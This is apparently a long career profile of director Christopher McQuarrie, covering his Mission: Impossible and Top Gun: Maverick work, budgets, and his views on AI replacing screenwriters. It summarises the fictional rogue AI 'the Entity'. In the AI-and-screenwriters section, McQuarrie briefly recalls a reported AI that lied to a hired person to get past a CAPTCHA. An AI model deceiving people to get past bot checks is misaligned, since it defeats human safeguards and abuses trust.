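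This time McQuarrie wanted the locations before the script. The location scouts objected that they could not look for places without knowing what would happen there. He replied that the location would tell them, as he recounted to Swinson for *Rhythm Over Flare*. He thought that if he had described the action first, the scouts would have found him somewhere practical and ugly. They began production with a 33-page script. He worked out a gunfight in London on the day of the shoot, arriving two hours early and starting from what the characters had to do in the next scene.

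McQuarrie had a much darker plot in mind at first. Ethan would take on the identity of a terrorist, John Lark, and spend most of the film proving to other criminals that he was evil, until viewers wondered whether he was enjoying it. Cruise liked this and suggested making it darker still. But McQuarrie struggled to write it, partly because he did not believe any audience would think Ethan had really turned.

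In August 2017, Cruise broke his ankle jumping between two buildings, and filming stopped for seven or eight weeks. McQuarrie began editing the film during the break, and he says he discovered things he would normally have noticed only after the shoot. By his account in Den of Geek, he also used the time to face the fact that the dark plot was not working. In the finished film, Ethan pretends to be Lark for a much shorter time, and Walker is the real Lark.

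McQuarrie told Den of Geek that Cruise doesn't ask him for particular scenes but wants him to create the right feelings. When Cruise watched the opening mission of *Fallout*, he said he couldn't feel the team. McQuarrie had wanted to keep the scene very short and had assumed that viewers already knew the characters, but he went back and added dialogue between them. Cruise reacts much as an audience would, but he is also the star and a producer, so McQuarrie can hardly ignore him.

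McQuarrie and Cruise were willing to cut expensive footage. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tom Cruise’s ‘Mission Impossible’ director didn’t really mean to shoot so many stunts*, McQuarrie says he cut two giant stunts from *Fallout* that had been in the first trailer but kept a quiet scene of Ilsa following Ethan. He was proudest of that. Cruise jumped out of a plane 106 times for the film, which made $791 million worldwide. Estimates of its budget range from $178 million to $250 million, partly because of the wait for Cruise's ankle to heal.

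### The case against working this way

McQuarrie likes to say that setbacks nearly always help a film if nobody panics. While he was shooting *Fallout* in Paris in 2017, Hollywood's writers were close to a strike. He was stuck on page 70 of the script, and about thirty pages of action existed only as storyboards, previsualizations, and sets and rigs under construction. He had a friend write up the action in script form and arranged for a writer to fly out for an emergency ten days. After that, he said, "the lights were going to go out". He was lucky that the strike did not happen, but a finished script would have spared him the worry.

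The method is also hard on other people. Actors arrive without knowing what they will be playing, and crews build sets for scenes that may be cut. Renner declined to return for *Fallout*, partly because constant script changes on the two previous films had kept him from his family.

It is also expensive. McQuarrie has mentioned a rough rule that a film must make three times its cost to break even. By that rule, *Rogue Nation* needed $450 million and easily made more. *Fallout*, the most successful film in the series, needed between about $534 million and $750 million, depending on which budget estimate is used. At the higher figure, it would have only just made a profit.

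The partnership's worst result was *The Mummy* (2017), a horror film that Alex Kurtzman directed for Universal, with McQuarrie as one of three credited screenwriters. According to Business Insider's *Tom Cruise reportedly had excessive control of box-office disaster 'The Mummy'*, Universal gave Cruise approval of the script and control over postproduction. *Variety*, as relayed by The Playlist, reported that Cruise had two other writers work with McQuarrie on a new script, which turned a scary film into an ordinary Tom Cruise vehicle. The Independent put the rumoured budget at more than $190 million, before marketing. Critics hated the film, and it made about $410 million worldwide, well short of three times its cost.

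*The Mummy* is weak evidence against the way McQuarrie makes his own films, because he did not direct it and most of the complaints were about Cruise. It does count against the idea that a film will turn out well as long as the two of them keep rewriting it. McQuarrie's attempts to rescue other directors don't always work either. He told Scriptnotes about one who ignored his advice on handling the producers and lost control of the film. Because so much of this work is uncredited, there is no way to count the failures, and he and Cruise naturally talk about the successes.

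### *Top Gun: Maverick*

As early as 2010, McQuarrie received an offer to write a sequel to *Top Gun*, Cruise's 1986 hit about Navy fighter pilots. He joined *Top Gun: Maverick* (2022) in October 2018, when Joseph Kosinski was already directing it. Ehren Kruger, Eric Warren Singer and McQuarrie received screenplay credit, and Peter Craig and Justin Marks received story credit. McQuarrie was also a producer.

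In Scriptnotes' *McQuarrie Returns* (2023), McQuarrie says that the draft of *Top Gun: Maverick* he received had a lot of "fan service" and repeated scenes from the original. Cruise was sure audiences would suspect a cash grab, though executives might assume they would come for him and the title. McQuarrie kept some familiar moments as echoes. In /Film's *Top Gun: Maverick Writers Christopher McQuarrie And Justin Marks*, he says he tried not to look directly at the first film. He did want to keep its sense of a family that viewers would like to join.

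Cruise had told Marks that there could be no sequel without Iceman, Maverick's former rival. The first film had shown the two men as friends for about thirty seconds, at the end, and McQuarrie had to suggest that the friendship had lasted 36 years. He established Iceman as a legend long before the character appears, but gave most of the credit to whoever had cast Val Kilmer as Iceman.

Singer remembers the script differently. In Creative Screenwriting's *Structurally, It's A Sports Movie*, he says he wrote the first few drafts and laid the film down "pretty much as you see it on screen now". He had researched it at the Navy's Top Gun school and designed the mission with pilots. This is hard to reconcile with McQuarrie's description of a draft full of old scenes. But Kruger also worked on the script, and Singer may be describing the plot while McQuarrie is describing how scenes played. The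 shared credit suggests that neither man wrote the film alone.

Singer's cousin Shaun Gray later sued Paramount, saying he had written scenes for the film without credit or payment. A judge dismissed the suit in January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Paramount Defeats Writer's 'Top Gun: Maverick' Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reported. The judge held that Gray could not claim copyright in scenes that used Paramount's characters and world, and let the studio's countersuit go ahead.

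McQuarrie says that *Maverick* changed how he intends to start every film. He begins a *Mission: Impossible* film with the stunts and setpieces, but now he wants to begin by asking how the audience should feel when they leave the cinema. If the answer is anything other than feeling great and wanting to see the film again, he wonders why anyone would make it. When a critic complained that every moment of *Maverick* seemed designed for maximum emotional effect, McQuarrie replied that this was the point.

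Craig Mazin, a screenwriter and co-host of Scriptnotes, objected that people can also value a film that makes them sad, citing *The Dark Knight* as a huge hit that doesn't leave anyone feeling warm. He added that *The Usual Suspects* had made him feel terrible but satisfied. McQuarrie agreed that "satisfied" was the better word and said he was mainly thinking of films that cost $150 million or more. This position is much more reasonable, and it allows for films like *The Usual Suspects*, which won him his Oscar.

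*Maverick* cost between $170 million and $177 million and made about $1.5 billion worldwide, more than any other film of Cruise's career. McQuarrie says a surprising share of this came from repeat viewers. The film received six Academy Award nominations, including best picture and best adapted screenplay, both of which named McQuarrie, and won for its sound. He had already started making the next *Mission: Impossible* when *Maverick* came out, so he could apply his new first question only to the films after that.

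## The two Reckoning films, the AI villain and work since, 2019 to 2026

McQuarrie was reluctant to make another *Mission: Impossible* film after *Fallout*, as he had been before it. But in January 2019 he agreed to write and direct two more, and Cruise announced that they would film them back to back. Paramount planned to release one in July 2021 and the other in August 2022. They came out in 2023 and 2025, as *Dead Reckoning* (originally subtitled *Part One*) and *The Final Reckoning*.

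McQuarrie wrote both Reckoning films with Erik Jendresen. They tell a single story, which he divided because of its length. In GamesRadar+'s *Chris McQuarrie opens up on Dead Reckoning*, he says he wanted to cut scenes because the film could do without them, not because it was too long or because cinemas needed to fit in more screenings a day. He had hoped for a four-hour epic that he could split into two two-hour films. *Dead Reckoning* runs for 163 minutes and *The Final Reckoning* for 170, which together is more than an hour and a half longer than he had hoped.

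McQuarrie's first instinct was to avoid splitting the story in two because other series were doing the same. He also didn't trust viewers to come back for the second half. Shortly before *Dead Reckoning* opened, he told GamesRadar+ that he was more frightened than he had been on his first *Mission: Impossible* film.

### Choosing the villain

The series had already used nuclear, chemical and biological threats, as well as the Rabbit's Foot, an object that the third film left unexplained. In 2018 and 2019 McQuarrie and Cruise looked for something new. Talking about information technology and its effect on people's lives led them to AI, McQuarrie told Collider in remarks that SlashFilm's *Christopher McQuarrie Likens Mission* reprinted.

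McQuarrie began with the audience's fears. He said that people who went to see *Top Gun* in 1986 were worried about the Cold War, and that they enjoyed the film because it left them feeling that everything would be all right. He thought audiences were now anxious about technology rather than the Cold War or the war on terror, and he wanted to use that anxiety and then relieve it.

McQuarrie worried that the idea might be too abstract. He recalls telling Cruise that two or three years earlier it would have been "too intellectual for most people". Gizmodo's *Christopher McQuarrie Talks Dead Reckoning’s Timely Villain* treats this as a sign that the two men hesitated in 2018. But the remark is about an earlier time, so he may have been telling Cruise that audiences were now ready.

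By another account, the filmmakers came up with the Entity itself only in 2020, after a scheduling conflict forced out Nicholas Hoult, who was going to play the human villain. Both accounts can be true if McQuarrie and Cruise chose the subject early and invented the character later. Either way, they chose AI well before OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made it a daily topic of conversation. The idea was new to *Mission: Impossible*, but films had featured murderous computers for decades. Gizmodo remarked that the Entity's actions will not much surprise anyone who has seen one of those films.

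### What the Entity does

The Entity begins as an American cyberweapon for sabotaging the *Sevastopol*, a new Russian submarine. It goes out of control, tricks the crew into sinking themselves with their own torpedo, and escapes into the world's computer networks. Its source code stays in the wreck, locked in a chamber that opens only with a two-part key. Governments want the key so they can control the Entity, but Ethan wants to destroy it.

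In *Dead Reckoning* the Entity mostly works by forgery and prediction. It breaks into the team's radio and imitates the voice of Benji, one of Ethan's friends, to send Ethan the wrong way in Venice. It also correctly predicts that an assassin on its own side will betray it. In *The Final Reckoning* it seizes control of the world's nuclear weapons with help from a doomsday cult. Luther, the team's hacker, writes malware to use against it, and Ethan dives to the submarine to fetch its source code. The malware and source code together trick the Entity into moving onto a small drive, where Grace, a thief who has joined the team, traps it just before the missiles launch.

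Ethan can't chase or fight software, so the Entity has a human agent, Gabriel. Esai Morales took the part after Hoult left. McQuarrie noticed that Morales and Cruise were about the same age, and he made Gabriel a killer from Ethan's life before Ethan became a spy. This gave the story a personal quarrel. McQuarrie also raised the stakes by having Gabriel kill Ilsa, the British agent McQuarrie had invented for *Rogue Nation*.

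The Entity still needed a presence on screen. The director Edgar Wright went to a late test screening and asked why there was no sound to signal when it was there. McQuarrie and Cruise then created one.

### *Dead Reckoning*, 2020 to 2023

The pandemic reached Italy in February 2020 and stopped the production just as it was about to film in Venice. Filming resumed that September, stopped again for a week in October after 12 people in Italy tested positive, and finished in September 2021. In December 2020 somebody leaked a recording of Cruise shouting at two crew members for breaking the COVID rules. Much of the public took his side, because another shutdown would have put many people out of work.

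McQuarrie had his own bad publicity over a bridge. He wanted to send a train off a real one, and after Switzerland refused to allow explosions, the production looked at a disused railway bridge in Poland that was more than a century old. Historians, railway enthusiasts and members of the Polish parliament protested. In August 2020 McQuarrie replied that nobody had ever planned to blow up the bridge and that only unsafe parts of it might have gone. But he also wrote that "to open up the area to tourism, the bridge needed to go", which is hard to reconcile with the denial. Poland gave the bridge legal protection. The crew instead built a piece of railway and bridge at the edge of an English quarry, and in August 2021 they pushed a full-size mock locomotive over it.

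*Dead Reckoning* opened on July 12, 2023, two years late. Critics loved it, and it received two Academy Award nominations. But *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer* opened nine days later, and *Dead Reckoning*'s ticket sales in the United States and Canada fell by 65 percent in its second weekend. It grossed $571 million worldwide, $220 million less than *Fallout*.

The film cost $291 million, or about $220 million after an insurer paid $71 million for losses caused by the pandemic. McQuarrie's rule is that a film must earn three times its cost to break even, which meant $660 million even at the lower figure. *Variety* estimated that Paramount would lose around $100 million if the film didn't reach $600 million. The film was expensive partly because of the pandemic and partly because the plan was extremely ambitious.

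### AI and screenwriters

Hollywood's writers had been on strike since May, partly over the use of AI, when *Dead Reckoning* came out. The actors joined them two days later. McQuarrie had recently discussed AI on Scriptnotes, which published the transcript on June 20, 2023.

He expected studios to try it. He said they would love to get rid of writers, and that the industry is always convincing itself it has found a faster and cheaper way to make films. He compared AI to digital cameras, which were supposed to save money but, in his experience, only meant hiring more people to run them. But he believed there would always be room for well-made stories as long as somebody insisted on making them.

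He mainly argued that AI could imitate empathy and taste but would never supply them. By empathy he meant a writer's ability to become the viewer in the cinema and feel what that viewer will feel. He says he picked up much the same skill while working as a cinema guard, and he thinks screenwriting courses cannot teach it to people either.

McQuarrie concedes that a machine can imitate empathy, and viewers have only the finished film to judge by. His argument therefore works only if the imitation is noticeably worse than the real thing, which depends on how good the machines become. He seemed to realize this, since he limited the claim to the short term and to what he understood about AI, and added, "I'll probably be eating my words in six months".

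McQuarrie was more convincing about how studios would come to use AI. Mazin thought studios choosing between a mediocre human and a mediocre computer should hire the human. McQuarrie, playing the businessman, said he would hire the machine because it would finish sooner. Studios often need a document more than a good script. An executive might sincerely want a writer, but the deal would take three weeks and the draft many more, while the production needed pages within 48 hours. After enough such "honest compromises", AI would become a necessity.

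Mazin objected that some companies, such as HBO, do put quality first. He wanted the unions to demand a simple rule that only humans write. McQuarrie doubted it would hold, because a studio could always invent a human author. He was sure some writers would put their names on an AI's script for a tenth of the usual fee.

McQuarrie's advice was to become a writer-producer, someone who can write the material and stay to see it made. A writer-producer could also earn a living repairing what the AI had broken. The advice is sensible, and it is roughly what saved his own career on *Valkyrie*, but it is easier to follow for someone who already has Tom Cruise's trust. Mazin pointed out that writers learn on mediocre jobs and will never get the chance to become good if machines take those jobs.

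McQuarrie also thought AI would still need people to do things in the physical world. He mentioned an article about an AI that hired a person to get it past a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep out bots, and lied to do it. The Entity uses Gabriel in a similar way.

### *The Final Reckoning*, 2021 to 2025

In February 2021 Paramount gave up the plan to film the two movies back to back. McQuarrie was still rewriting the second film that November. He started shooting it in March 2022, more than a year before the first one opened, so he was well into it before he knew how audiences would respond to the Entity. The actors' strike stopped filming in July 2023. Filming resumed in March 2024, paused again when a submarine malfunctioned, and finished by November.

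The studio postponed the second film from June 2024 to May 2025. It dropped the title *Dead Reckoning Part Two* in October 2023 and announced *The Final Reckoning* a year later. It also removed *Part One* from the first film's title when that film reached streaming. The new title was presumably easier to sell to people who had skipped the first film, although the story still depended on that film.

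For Ethan's dive to the *Sevastopol*, the crew built a steel cylinder 60 feet across that weighed a thousand tons. It could turn all the way around, tilt 45 degrees either way, and sink into a tank holding 8.5 million liters of water. The crew loaded each room of the submarine into it separately. In The Credits' *Tom Cruise and Christopher McQuarrie’s Final Dive*, McQuarrie says nobody really knew what the machine would do until they switched it on. They did know how fast it could turn, so they used previsualization to test camera positions with the set a fifth full of water, half full and completely full.

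The cylinder turned slowly, and Cruise's wet diving suit weighed nearly 125 pounds out of the water. McQuarrie decided to make the whole sequence slow, as if Ethan were caught inside a giant gear. He and Jendresen started with the ending, apparently of this sequence, and worked backward. McQuarrie assumes viewers know that Ethan will survive, much as they knew the outcome of *Valkyrie*, and he tries to keep them from seeing how Ethan could.

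McQuarrie considered killing Ethan. While editing the last action sequence, in which Ethan falls spinning into a cloud, he realized he could cut straight to a grave and the sacrifice would feel sufficient. He decided against it because he did not think a hero has to die for a story to end.

### Reviews and losses

On Rotten Tomatoes, 80 percent of 427 reviews of *The Final Reckoning* are positive. Peter Bradshaw of *The Guardian* gave it five stars and called it wildly silly and wildly entertaining. Most critics admired the action, but many disliked the first hour, which explains the plot and recalls the earlier films at length. Brian Tallerico of RogerEbert.com called that hour "the worst segment in the entire franchise", though he thought the best action made up for it.

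McQuarrie told The Credits that he and Cruise have a different idea of what *Mission: Impossible* is about than viewers waiting for the stunts. He finds the character drama in the long opening compelling but accepts that not everyone does. He urged doubters to see the film again, saying that everyone he knew who had done so reacted completely differently. People who choose to watch a nearly three-hour film twice are not a fair sample, however. McQuarrie also wrote *The Usual Suspects* for a second viewing, though that film worked on the first viewing too.

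He said that he and Cruise had applied the lessons of *Dead Reckoning*. He did not say what the lessons were, but they evidently did not include making the film shorter. *Fallout* had also put its explanations first, but they took only about twenty minutes.

*The Final Reckoning* made $599 million worldwide, slightly more than its predecessor. Its budget is estimated at $300 million to $400 million, so by McQuarrie's rule of three times the cost, it needed $900 million to $1.2 billion. Some of the cost came from strikes and delays that he could not have prevented, but both Reckoning films fell well short of that multiple under any of the budget estimates.

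### Why Ethan keeps the Entity

At the end, Grace hands Ethan the drive containing the Entity, and he walks away with it. The director Guillermo del Toro had wanted to hear the Entity scream in defeat. Explaining his choice to *Empire* in 2025, McQuarrie said, "You can't put the genie back in the bottle," as quoted in Gizmodo's *Ethan Hunt Doesn’t Die in the New ‘Mission Impossible’*. Experts who had worked on AI since its early days told him that only AI can now combat AI. He came to think destroying the Entity would be hollow, because somebody else could make another. Letting Ethan keep it went against everything he and his colleagues had believed about the story, but he felt the film led to that ending.

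People defeat the Entity with malware, a trick and good timing, without a second AI on their side, so the plot does not really illustrate what the experts told him. The ending does follow from his other point, that getting rid of one system would not stop people from building more. It is also less comforting than he had promised in 2023, when he compared the story to *Top Gun*, because the world survives but has to trust Ethan with the Entity.

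### After *Mission: Impossible*

When *Empire* asked whether he had finished with the series, McQuarrie said he wanted to say yes, but that Cruise was a tricky "force of nature". He said he would return only for a film he desperately wanted to make.

The only new film a studio has definitely approved is a thriller with Denzel Washington. Gonzalez (2026), in *Denzel Washington Teams With Christopher McQuarrie for Thriller at Amazon MGM*, reported on October 20 that Amazon MGM Studios and United Artists would make the film and release it in cinemas on October 1, 2027. Scott Stuber now runs United Artists, which made *Valkyrie* under Cruise and Wagner.

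Washington will play a former police detective serving a life sentence, whom the authorities release with terminal brain cancer and six months to live. He tries to make peace with his daughter and grandson, but his criminal past catches up with him. The project was once called *The Frame*, according to mxdwn Movies' *Denzel Washington And Christopher McQuarrie Team Up For An Original Thriller* (2026), and had no title when the studios announced it. Hopson's *Denzel Washington/Christopher McQuarrie Film Titled 'Compassionate Release', Eigil Bryld As DP* (2026) gives the title as *Compassionate Release*, citing the trade publication *Production Weekly*. The story, writers and release date match those of the announced project, so it is the same film. Shooting was due to start in November 2026. That month, mxdwn Movies' *Miles Caton To Join Denzel Washington In Christopher McQuarrie’s New Thriller*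 (2026) reported that Caton, known for *Sinners*, and Teyonah Parris were joining the cast.

Scott Barkan and Gregg Zehentner wrote the script. McQuarrie has had a writing credit on every film he has directed so far, so this would be his first without one, although he may well rewrite the script. It will also be his first film as director without Cruise since *The Way of the Gun*. In 2022 the two were planning an action thriller and a musical together, and in 2025 McQuarrie was still talking about a third *Top Gun*, so Hopson's conclusion that their partnership seems to be over is probably premature.

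His other two projects are much less certain. In early October 2026, Sony was still negotiating for the film rights to *Battlefield*, a series of war games that has sold about 110 million copies. Flickering Myth's *Christopher McQuarrie to direct Michal B. Jordan-led Battlefield adaptation for Sony* reported that McQuarrie would write, direct and produce the film, and that Jordan would also produce it and might star. McQuarrie is also developing *King Conan*, a fantasy film he would write and direct, which has no release date.
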